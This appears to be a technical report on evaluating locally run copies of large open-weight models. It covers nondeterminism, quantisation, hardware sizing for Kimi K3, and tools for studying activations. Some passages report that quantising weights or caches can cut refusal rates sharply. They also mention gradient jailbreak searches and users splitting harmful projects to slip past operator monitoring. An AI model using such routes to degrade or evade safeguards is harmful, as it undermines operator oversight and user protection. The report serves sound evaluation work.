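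Thinking Machines Lab concluded that most of the randomness people see comes from changes in the batch size. Many people had blamed chance, thinking that the order of additions depended on which core happened to finish first, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this way. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, it got exactly the same result every time. Other customers' traffic changes the batch size on a public service. The batch size usually changes on a local copy too, because testers tend to send many questions at once and the batch shrinks as replies finish.

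A slightly different logit matters only if two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question. Once two replies differ by a word, the model is continuing two different texts, so the rest of the replies can differ greatly.

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

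Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur. In the three small models they tested, the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other for about 1% of tokens. Moving from one type of GPU to another typically changed the gap by 0.063. A gap smaller than that occurs for roughly 0.6% of tokens, and only about half of the changes go in the direction that closes it, so the chance $p$ of a different token is around 0.3% at each step. For a reply of $L$ tokens, the chance of at least one difference is:

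$$P = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

This comes to about 26% for 100 tokens, 78% for 500 and over 99% for 2,000, so a reasoning model with a long chain of thought will almost always diverge somewhere. The estimate is rough, and Cooper and colleagues' own predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured. In their tests on three types of GPU, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

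Different text can still lead to the same answer, so the effect on scores is smaller. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. This table shows how much each model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, varied across the set-ups (standard deviation in percentage points):

| Model | BF16 (16 bits) | FP16 (16 bits, more digits) | FP32 (32 bits) |
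|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two reasoning models' replies also varied in length, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens in BF16. AIME 2024 exaggerates the effect on accuracy because each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the standard deviation was never above 1.6 points. The researchers did not test large models, which may be more stable or less.

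A gap of a few points between a local copy and the official service on a short benchmark is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Yuan and colleagues recommend running each problem many times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. With 64 runs per problem, the standard deviation of the average AIME 2024 scores across six set-ups was below 0.9 points for all four models, even in BF16.

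### What exact repeatability costs

Testers who need identical replies can force the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. However, this method is slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component.

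The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the repeatable mode caused an average slowdown of 34%, with most cases between 25% and 45%. The mode did not then support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and spreading a model over more than two GPUs needed further changes. These limits ruled out most of the largest open-weight models.

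The LLM-42 system generates text at normal speed. For requests that need repeatable output, it periodically checks the text against a repeatable version and redoes any part that differs. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that on a conventional server, a single such request can cut throughput by 56%, because the whole batch has to run in the slow mode. The system therefore helps a company with a few such requests among thousands. A tester usually wants every reply to be repeatable, and *CoRun* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that LLM-42 was slower in that case than fixing the order of additions throughout.

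Two types of GPU can still give different results even if each uses the same order of additions for every batch size, because their software and circuits can add numbers differently. Running everything in 32 bits nearly eliminates the differences but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With their method, the text differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems. Cooper and colleagues imposed one order of additions on every GPU for the multiplications that make up most of the computation. The text was identical on all three types of GPU in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and differed on only one problem in the twelfth. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method. They tested its repeatability and speed only on single Nvidia GPUs, with models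 of up to 8 billion parameters.

Exact repeatability is most useful in experiments that change one thing, such as steering, because any difference in the reply must come from that change. It doesn't make a benchmark score more accurate. If 12 set-ups give 12 different scores, a tester who fixes the order of additions will get the same one of those scores every time, but it could be the highest or the lowest.

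### Rounding the weights

Quantisation is a much coarser kind of rounding that changes the weights themselves to save memory. A 4-bit version typically divides the weights into small groups and allows 16 values in each. If the weights in a group range from −0.75 to 0.75, the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.35. An 8-bit version allows 256 values over the same range, so the error is at most about 0.003.

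According to Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. Such a copy is nearly as capable as the original, and capability is usually the only thing anyone checks.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good text quality after quantisation means that refusals have survived as well. He compared versions of six small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the biggest change in the refusal rate that he found for each format, with a language model judging the replies:

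| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Three of these formats use about 4 bits, but one barely affected refusals while the other two sometimes reduced them drastically. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while direct refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Someone who checked only text quality would have approved all seven. However, Kadadekar's quality measures mostly compare the wording with reference texts, so they are a weak test of capability. In another model, quality and refusals both fell sharply.

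Kaya's results help explain why the number of bits is a poor guide. He compared 4-bit copies of three models with their originals, and two of the models changed in opposite directions. When he wrote the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B was more cautious than its original. It complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, and refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. The third model showed no significant change.

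He then changed the original weights by the same amount in other ways. Random errors of that size changed the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but these changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the errors changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore came from the specific pattern of errors. Because that pattern differs between quantised versions, a tester has to compare each version with its original.

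Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused over 20 points less often, while Kaya's 4-bit copy became more cautious. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different prompts and Kaya's AWQ version did not become more cautious. Both studies tested small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive to quantization.

The results for 8 bits are more reassuring, since no 8-bit copy in Kaya's tests showed a clear change in its overall rate of harmful replies. Between 3% and 10% of individual prompts did get a different verdict, but the changes in both directions roughly cancelled out. A single prompt that the 8-bit copy answers and the original refuses is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of quantisation.

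Serving software can also quantise the cache, where it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This doesn't change the weights, so a tester who checked only the model files would miss it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of a set of harmful requests with a normal cache, 64.4% with an 8-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache.

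Refusal tests may not reveal every problem in a quantised model. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that quantised models still refused harmful requests and picked unbiased answers in multiple-choice tests, but offered stereotypes in about 24% to 27% of their answers to open questions. This is good evidence that short tests can miss stereotyping, but much weaker evidence that quantisation caused it, since the rate hardly varied with the amount of compression and the article gives no figure for uncompressed models. Ferrara also calls the link between heavier compression and more bias uncertain. His request that evaluators state the precision and configuration they tested makes sense whether or not quantisation was the cause.

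A copy that uses few bits per weight can still match the original. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so the 4-bit version is the one Moonshot intended people to use. To predict how a service behaves, a tester should run the same version as the service.

### How CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI had to choose between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of GLM-5.2. It chose the 8-bit version because, based on a listing on OpenRouter, Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends for context length, reply length, temperature, top-p and the system prompt. It also set the model to think as long as possible and preserved its reasoning between steps, which testers can easily fail to do with Kimi K3.

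To check for errors, CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had followed much the same procedure but reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's custom prompt, which asks the model to set out an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt offers no mathematical help, so some of the lost marks may have been correct answers that the grading software couldn't find, although CAISI doesn't give a cause. An outsider who missed the prompt in Z.ai's documentation would have underestimated the model without seeing any error message.

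Reproducing two scores makes a badly broken set-up unlikely. But both benchmarks consist of self-contained questions with definite answers, which a model can normally answer without calling a tool or continuing an earlier conversation. Faulty handling of tool calls could therefore ruin the results on long programming and hacking tasks without affecting either score. Reproducing one of the developer's agent results as well would have been a stronger check, but it is harder to do because agent scores also depend on the surrounding software. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, for example, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, agent software and token budget.

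The check is not very precise either. CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, give or take 2 points, so a copy that had lost a couple of points to some fault could still have passed. A science score also doesn't show whether the 8-bit version refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one. Kaya's and Kadadekar's results for 8-bit models suggest that any difference is small, but they tested much smaller models and other 8-bit formats. Finally, the check compares the copy with Z.ai's published results, which may be too high. If GLM-5.2 was trained on the benchmark questions, the copy would reproduce the inflated score.

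### What stays on the operator's servers

Running a model's weights locally, however carefully, does not reproduce the operator's own safeguards. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3 with its closed competitors gives some idea of how often such safeguards intervene. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered the model's score. On Moonshot's own 80-task programming benchmark, which includes some security work, Claude Fable 5 triggered 13 fallbacks and refused once, while OpenAI's safeguards against hacking intervened on ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks.

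Monitoring is even harder to study from a copy. For example, a user might split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. A tester who tries this on a private server can learn whether the model answers each question, but not whether the operator would have noticed the pattern and closed the account.

A local copy also stays the same after it is downloaded. Z.ai can change its system prompt, add a filter or replace the model without affecting CAISI's files, so the July results describe the service only until Z.ai changes it. The results still apply to anyone who runs the same 8-bit version privately with the same settings, because no outside operator can alter that setup.

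## What hardware does a copy need when the model does not fit on one machine?

A GPU works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so a tester who wants to run a local copy at full speed needs enough GPUs to hold the whole model at once. GPUs are normally installed in servers called nodes, each with eight GPUs connected by fast links. The published weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,561 GB, more than many of these nodes can hold.

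### Adding up the memory

The memory that a copy needs, $M$, has three parts:

$$M = P \times b + C + W$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, or weights, and $b$ is the number of bytes each one takes. $C$ is the cache for the text being processed. $W$ is working space for temporary results, the serving software and messages between GPUs. A byte is eight bits, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model take 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

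The chipmaker AMD (2026) published enough detail about Kimi K3 to calculate how much memory its weights need. All but one of the model's 93 layers each contain 896 "experts", small networks of three matrices, each 3,584 by 3,072. That gives 92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 2.72 trillion parameters, roughly 98% of the model. Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which every 32 weights also share an 8-bit scale. Each weight therefore takes an average of 4.25 bits, or 0.53125 bytes, and the experts need 1,446 GB. AMD got the same figure from the published files. The remaining 57 billion or so parameters are mostly 16-bit numbers and add about 114 GB.

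The cache grows with the length of each conversation and with the number of conversations running at once. For one conversation:

$$C = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{values per token and layer} \times \text{bytes per value}$$

Kimi K3 needs an unusually small cache because only 24 of its 93 layers keep a record of every token. The other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. Each of the 24 stores 576 values per token, so together they store about 14.5 billion values for a conversation at the model's limit of 1,048,576 tokens. SGLang estimates that the cache would be nearly four times as large if every layer kept a record of every token.

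AMD lists this cache at 14.5 GB, which is correct at one byte per value. Its printed formula uses two bytes, which would give 29 GB. The formula is probably wrong, because AMD's text and launch command both specify an 8-bit cache. Another formula in the same table also doesn't match its total. SGLang's figure of about 27 KB per token on each GPU is consistent with two bytes per value. A tester who keeps the cache at 16 bits would therefore need 29 GB on every GPU for a conversation of maximum length.

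Working space is harder to predict, and AMD's estimate leaves most of it out. Recording activations or fine-tuning the model requires even more memory.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs so much memory

In each of those 92 layers, a component called the router picks 16 of the 896 experts for each token, and two further experts run for every token. This design is called a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (less than 4%) for each token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a conventional model with 104 billion parameters.

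The next token may need a different 16 experts, though. If the router chose at random, a token would have a 98.2% chance (880/896) of not using a particular expert, and the chance that none of 256 tokens used it would be 0.982^256, or about 1%. After those 256 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, the text would have used about 99% of the experts in every layer. Real routers aren't random, and text on one subject may rely more on some experts than others, but a tester can't know in advance which ones a benchmark will need, so all of them have to stay in memory.

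### Fitting Kimi K3 onto eight GPUs

This table compares the model's 1,561 GB with the nominal memory of several set-ups. AMD makes the MI355X, and Nvidia makes the other GPUs.

| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Left over after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | Too small |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | Too small |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | Too small by 25 GB |
| 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
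| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |

The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, recommend eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest way to run the model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* gives a minimum of 16 for B200s. The developers also list the older H200 as verified, with a command that uses two nodes.

The table assumes that the GPUs share the weights equally, which is only roughly true. AMD worked out where its software puts every part of the model when eight GPUs share it:

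| Part of the model | Full size | One eighth | Held on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the router | 1,446.5 GB | 180.8 GB | 180.8 GB |
| Attention (mixes in earlier tokens) | 72.4 GB | 9.0 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Experts that always run, and the one ordinary layer | 25.8 GB | 3.2 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Everything else | 16.3 GB | 2.0 GB | 11.2 GB |
| **Total** | **1,560.9 GB** | **195.1 GB** | **205.1 GB** |

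Each GPU needs 205 GB instead of 195 GB because the software copies some parts of the model to all eight GPUs. Most of the extra 10 GB is in the last row. Before the chosen experts run, a matrix in each layer shrinks the token's activations from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and another expands the result afterwards. Every GPU holds these matrices and the router in full. AMD doesn't explain the choice, but splitting such small parts would save little memory and probably require more messages between GPUs. The copies increase memory use across the node by about 80 GB, or 5%.

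AMD estimates that the model and the cache for one conversation of maximum length take up 71% of each GPU's memory. vLLM's developers say the model barely fits on eight B300s, which have about the same amount of memory, but they are thinking of a service with many users, whereas AMD budgeted for a single conversation. Every GPU in AMD's layout stores the whole cache, so each further conversation of a million tokens takes another 14.5 GB on each of the eight, and at most six more would fit. A tester could run perhaps 200 conversations at once if each totaled about 20,000 tokens, including prompts and replies, so one such node has plenty of memory for most benchmarks.

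AMD's only reported test was a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, so its million-token figure is a calculation. vLLM's developers ran harder tests and got 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 93.5% that Moonshot reports on Hugging Face. A tester still needs to check their own installation, because vLLM's later guide to running the model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, warns that one wrong setting on AMD hardware can "corrupt output without an error". At launch, SGLang's documentation listed only its layouts for a single node of eight B300s as verified and advised users to measure accuracy again before relying on any layout.

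### Three ways to split a model

Serving software can divide a model among GPUs in three main ways, and large set-ups usually combine them.

In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every matrix. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5, where 3 and 4 are weights. One GPU holds the first weight and calculates 6, another holds the second and calculates 20, and they have to exchange results to get the sum, 26. This typically happens twice in each layer, so Kimi K3 needs around 186 exchanges to produce one token. Each message is small (7,168 numbers take 14 KB at 16 bits), but the GPUs can't continue until it arrives. The links inside a node deliver it very quickly, whereas an ordinary network between nodes adds a delay to every exchange.

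Tensor parallelism also requires slices of equal size. Kimi K3 has 96 attention heads, each of which normally stays whole on one GPU, and works with lists of 7,168 numbers. The largest number that divides both 96 and 7,168 is 32, so a tester can't use tensor parallelism alone to spread the model over 40 or 64 GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. With four nodes, the first might hold layers 1 to 24, the second layers 25 to 47, and so on. A token's activations cross the network only when they pass from one node to the next, which happens three times instead of 186, so slow links are much more tolerable. However, a single request keeps only one node busy at a time, so the extra nodes don't make its reply faster. They are useful when the tester sends many prompts at once.

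In expert parallelism, different GPUs hold different experts. With 32 GPUs, each would hold 28 of the 896 experts in every layer of Kimi K3. The software sends a token's activations, which are a list of numbers, to the GPUs that hold its 16 chosen experts, then collects the results. The traffic grows with the number of tokens, the number of experts chosen per token and the length of the list. Kimi K3 shortens the list to 3,584 numbers, which halves the traffic. If many tokens pick the same few experts, the GPUs that hold those experts take longer and the others have to wait.

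Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, ran 768 simulations of these trade-offs for Kimi K3 and three other models on 32 GPUs, varying the server design, the network settings and how the model was split. In the main comparisons, communication that the GPUs could not overlap with computation took up 90% to 96% of the time. Splitting each matrix 16 ways and the experts 2 ways took 3.7 to 4.35 times as long as splitting each matrix 2 ways and the experts 16 ways. On the same type of network, one common method for handling congestion was 24% to 36% slower than another.

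These results cover reading a prompt of 4,096 tokens, where each exchange carries data for thousands of tokens. When a model writes a reply, the messages are much smaller and the best way to split the model can differ. vLLM's developers find that tensor parallelism gives a single user faster replies, while spreading experts over many GPUs lets the system serve more users but can slow each reply. The simulations also use artificial workloads, so they are better evidence about which layouts suit slow links than about actual running times.

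### Kimi K3 on 32 older GPUs

The day after Moonshot released the weights, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on cheaper hardware, using 32 H100s in four nodes connected by ordinary Ethernet (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The team used tensor and expert parallelism across all 32 GPUs. Each node downloaded a complete copy of the weights in about 32 minutes, and the model was ready 11 minutes after the software started.

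Hyperstack measured 59.6 GB of weights on each card, although an equal share would have been under 50 GB. Most of the difference is probably due to parts of the model that are copied in full to every card, which take up the same space on each one however many cards are used. Yuan, Xi and Liu assume equal shares and conclude that 32 accelerators with 64 GB each could hold the model's weights. Hyperstack's measurement suggests that such cards would have almost no room for anything else.

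Hyperstack's cluster generated a single reply at 5.8 tokens a second, and four replies at once at a combined 14 tokens a second. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second for a single reply on eight GB300s (B300s that Nvidia packages with its own CPUs). A reasoning model that generates 20,000 tokens to answer a hard question would take nearly an hour on Hyperstack's cluster and three minutes on the newer GB300s.

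Slow links help explain this. At 5.8 tokens a second, each token takes 172 milliseconds. Each token requires 186 exchanges, so an average delay of just under a millisecond per exchange would account for all of that time. But Hyperstack's cards had other disadvantages. H100s cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so the software had to convert the weights during each calculation. The fast links inside each node also connected only pairs of cards.

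vLLM and Nvidia have each published a pipeline layout for Kimi K3 since Hyperstack said that no approved one existed. Nvidia's deployment guide uses 32 H200s, with tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline parallelism between the four nodes. Each user gets about 40 tokens a second with four requests running. H200s are better cards than Hyperstack's, so the speed isn't due to the layout alone. In the same guide, sixteen newer GB200s with fast links between nodes produced 20.1 tokens a second per GPU, compared with 3.5 for the H200s.

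Hyperstack also advertises the full million-token context, and its server reported that limit, but according to its log the cache had space for only 140,352 tokens. Even if the software had used all the memory left on the cards, the cache would have held only about half a million. The longest tasks would therefore fail on this cluster.

A limit on reply length can also lower a score. vLLM's developers note that Kimi K3 reasons at length before answering, and that a low score more often comes from a cut-off answer than from a wrong one. A tester who sets a tight limit because of little memory or a slow cluster should count how many replies reach it.

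Layouts designed for commercial services can lack features that testers want. Nvidia's guide says that requests for log-probabilities are unsupported and may crash layouts that use separate GPUs to process prompts and generate replies. Even a tester who has all of the model's weights might have to change the serving software to get log-probabilities.

### Does Kimi K3 need 64 accelerators?

According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators with very fast links between them, because larger groups run the model more efficiently. GMI Cloud, which also rents out GPUs, presents this as a requirement for hosting the model. Yotta Labs (2026) correctly reports it as advice for production, but says the model needs at least a cluster of several nodes. The single-node set-ups from AMD, vLLM and SGLang show that GMI Cloud and Yotta Labs both overstate the minimum.

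The advice makes sense for a company with thousands of customers. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, so in a batch of 56 tokens, each expert processes one token on average, but the GPU still has to read all of that expert's weights from memory. With 2,800 tokens in the batch, each read serves about 50 tokens, so the GPU produces far more text per read. Running that many conversations together takes a lot of cache, and extra GPUs provide the memory for it.

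A tester with a few hundred questions will never use such a system's full capacity. Eight B300s or MI355Xs are enough, although each token will cost more than at a busy commercial host. vLLM's later guide makes a similar distinction between running the model, which takes at least eight GB300s, and handling "real production traffic", which takes several nodes.

### Smaller open-weight models

Most other large open-weight models fit on a single node. In this table, the memory figures marked as estimates come from multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes per parameter:

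| Model | Total parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest Nvidia node that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 to 1.7 trillion | 850–900 GB (estimate) | 8 H200s |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 750 GB at 8 bits (estimate) | 8 H200s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 594 GB at 4 bits | 8 H100s, but with very little room |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 150–160 GB (estimate) | 8 H100s, with most of the memory free |

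A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much memory it needs. Kimi K2.6 has more parameters than GLM-5.3 but needs less memory because each weight takes up less space. The Kimi figures come from a self-hosting guide by Lushbinary, a weaker source than a developer's model card. On eight H100s, Kimi K2.6 would leave less than 6 GB per card for copied parts, cache and working space, so eight H200s are a safer choice.

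Published sizes for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because DeepSeek released more than one version. SemiAnalysis lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview and 1.7 trillion for the version of 13 August, while Nvidia's card (2026) for a model based on the August version gives 1.65 trillion. The memory requirement is modest because, according to DeepSeek's table as reproduced by FriendliAI, the experts use 4-bit weights and most of the rest of the model uses 8-bit weights.

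GLM-5.3 is the successor to GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested at 8 bits. If the two models are about the same size, the choice between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions also affected the hardware needed. The 8-bit version would fit on eight H200s with memory to spare, while the 16-bit version would need about 1,500 GB, almost all the memory of eight B200s.

### Slower and rougher copies

A tester without enough GPU memory can keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory. This is much cheaper and can be very large. One of vLLM's set-ups for Kimi K3 reserves 2,399 GB of it on a single node just to store cached prompts. The weights stay exactly the same, but ordinary memory is slow to read, which limits the speed of a single reply:

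$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bytes the memory can deliver per second}}{\text{bytes of weights needed per token}}$$

For each token, Kimi K3 uses 16/896 of the experts' 1,446 GB, or about 26 GB, plus nearly all of the other 114 GB. Suppose the ordinary memory delivers 300 GB a second, compared with 8,000 for one MI355X. If the whole model is in ordinary memory, the server can generate at most about two tokens a second. If the tester puts the 114 GB on two 80 GB GPUs and leaves only the experts in ordinary memory, the limit rises to about 12 tokens a second. Real speeds would be lower because the server also has to do the arithmetic or move the experts' weights to the GPUs.

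At 12 tokens a second, the machine generates about a million tokens a day. It could answer 500 refusal prompts in half a day at 1,000 tokens per answer. One pass through the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, at 20,000 tokens per answer, would take nearly four days, and 16 passes would take about two months. Running several questions together would shorten this, but less than it would on GPUs, because different tokens use different experts, so the server has to read more weights. Long agent tasks are mostly impractical, and the model may fail those with a time limit only because the machine is slow.

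The other option is to store the weights in fewer bits. With 3-bit experts, Kimi K3 would take up around 1,220 GB, which fits on eight B200s. With 2-bit experts, it would take up around 880 GB, which fits on eight H200s. Yotta Labs mostly advises against this because Moonshot already trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so further rounding removes precision that the model learned to use.

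Kadadekar's results for 2-bit weights are a good reason not to measure refusals on such a copy. A tester also shouldn't conclude from the copy's failures that the original lacks a skill, but if the copy builds a working attack on a piece of software, the original very probably can too. The copy is also good enough for finding faults in the test software before renting a large cluster. For a small set of short prompts, running the original from ordinary memory is the better choice, since the answers come from the unaltered model, though slowly.

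### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading closed models, so nobody outside the companies can do these calculations for those models. A tester also couldn't assume that a copy would run on rented Nvidia servers. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on Google's chips as well. A developer that handed over a copy would have to reveal the model's size and would probably have to supply the software to run it.

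## What does it take to study the internals of a model that large?

A node that can run benchmarks on Kimi K3 may still lack the disk space, memory or software for studying its internals. Reading one layer's activations takes little more than running the model, but retraining all the weights takes about 20 times as many GPUs.

### Saving activations

Each of Kimi K3's 93 layers passes on a list of 7,168 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up:

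$$93 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 1{,}333{,}248 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.33 \text{ MB}$$

One pass through GPQA-Diamond at 20,000 tokens per answer would produce about 5.3 TB. 100 million tokens would produce 133 TB, or 85 times the size of the model's weights. These totals don't include the numbers inside each layer, such as the experts' intermediate results.

Few experiments need the activations from every layer at every token. Storing those from a single layer takes 14 KB per token, or 1.4 TB for 100 million tokens. Nguyen and colleagues recorded every layer for their probes, but only at the answer. Recording every layer for one token from each of 1,000 texts would take 1.3 GB on Kimi K3.

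A tester who already has a probe can apply it during the run and save only the score. That replaces 7,168 numbers with one for each token, so the scores for 100 million tokens take up 200 MB. But a tester who later thinks of a better probe has to run the model again.

Feature dictionaries need far more data. A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $a$ from a few entries in a long list of directions:

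$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are the directions, and the $f_i$ are their strengths, most of which are zero for any one token. Researchers look at the texts where a direction is strongest and give the direction a label, such as "division". Unlike someone training a probe, they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company built a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The company used 3 billion tokens, and the activations from one layer took up about 33 TB even after compression.

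### Gradients and fine-tuning

When a model generates text, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Computing gradients requires those activations again. For example, if a layer multiplies an input of 3 by a weight, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03. The weight's gradient depends on the input, so the software must either store that input or recompute it.

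A common compromise is to store one list per layer and recompute the rest. For Kimi K3, this again takes 1.33 MB per token. A 500-token prompt needs less than 1 GB, so a gradient search for short jailbreaks should fit on a node that can run the model. A million-token conversation would need about 1.4 TB, compared with at most 29 GB for the cache used to generate text.

Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory. The usual method needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that help set the size of each step. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is about 45 TB, which would require 20 nodes of eight B300s before counting activations. One such node could hold at most 144 billion parameters this way.

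Testers can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training small additions called adapters. If $W$ is a matrix in the model, the tester trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and runs the model with:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 has 51 million weights. An adapter in which $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows has 229,376, or 0.4% as many. Four such adapters in each of 93 layers would need only 1.4 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Adding the same kind of adapter to every matrix of Kimi K3's 896 experts per layer would take about 420 GB, which might still fit beside the model's weights on eight B300s if the training texts were short.

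Small adapters can change a model only in limited ways. If one brings out a hidden skill, the tester has the evidence they wanted, but if it fails, a larger adapter or full fine-tuning might still bring the skill out.

Kimi K3's 4-bit weights also make training harder. Before scaling, each weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Training typically changes a weight by a tiny amount, say from 1 to 1.01, and rounding would change it back to 1. Training methods that account for rounding therefore keep a more precise copy of each weight, round it whenever the model runs, and calculate gradients as if there were no rounding.

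The published files contain the rounded weights, so a tester must unpack them into a larger format before training all of them. Rounding them again can undo part of the training, which is a reason to test the re-rounded version. A tester who trains adapters instead can leave the 4-bit weights as they are, and the software briefly unpacks each matrix when it is needed. The gradients are still approximate because, according to Hugging Face, Kimi K3 also rounds its activations to 8 bits.

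### Why fast serving software hides activations

In simple research software, a tester can copy a layer's activations by adding a few lines of code. vLLM and SGLang run models much faster, partly through shortcuts that make copying activations harder. Goodfire describes several. The faster software joins tokens from many requests into one long list, so the lock-picking question might sit between a maths problem and a piece of code. It cuts long prompts into chunks and processes them separately. It splits the calculations among GPUs, so a tester who reads one GPU at the wrong moment gets only part of a result. It may also replay a prerecorded sequence of operations, which can't include a step that applies only to some prompts.

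vLLM's developers also merged many of Kimi K3's operations into single steps. The numbers in between never reach the memory where a tester could read them.

Mistakes in handling all this are easy to miss. If a tester's code matches activations to the wrong tokens, a probe trained on those activations will perform badly, and the tester may conclude that the model doesn't represent the property being tested.

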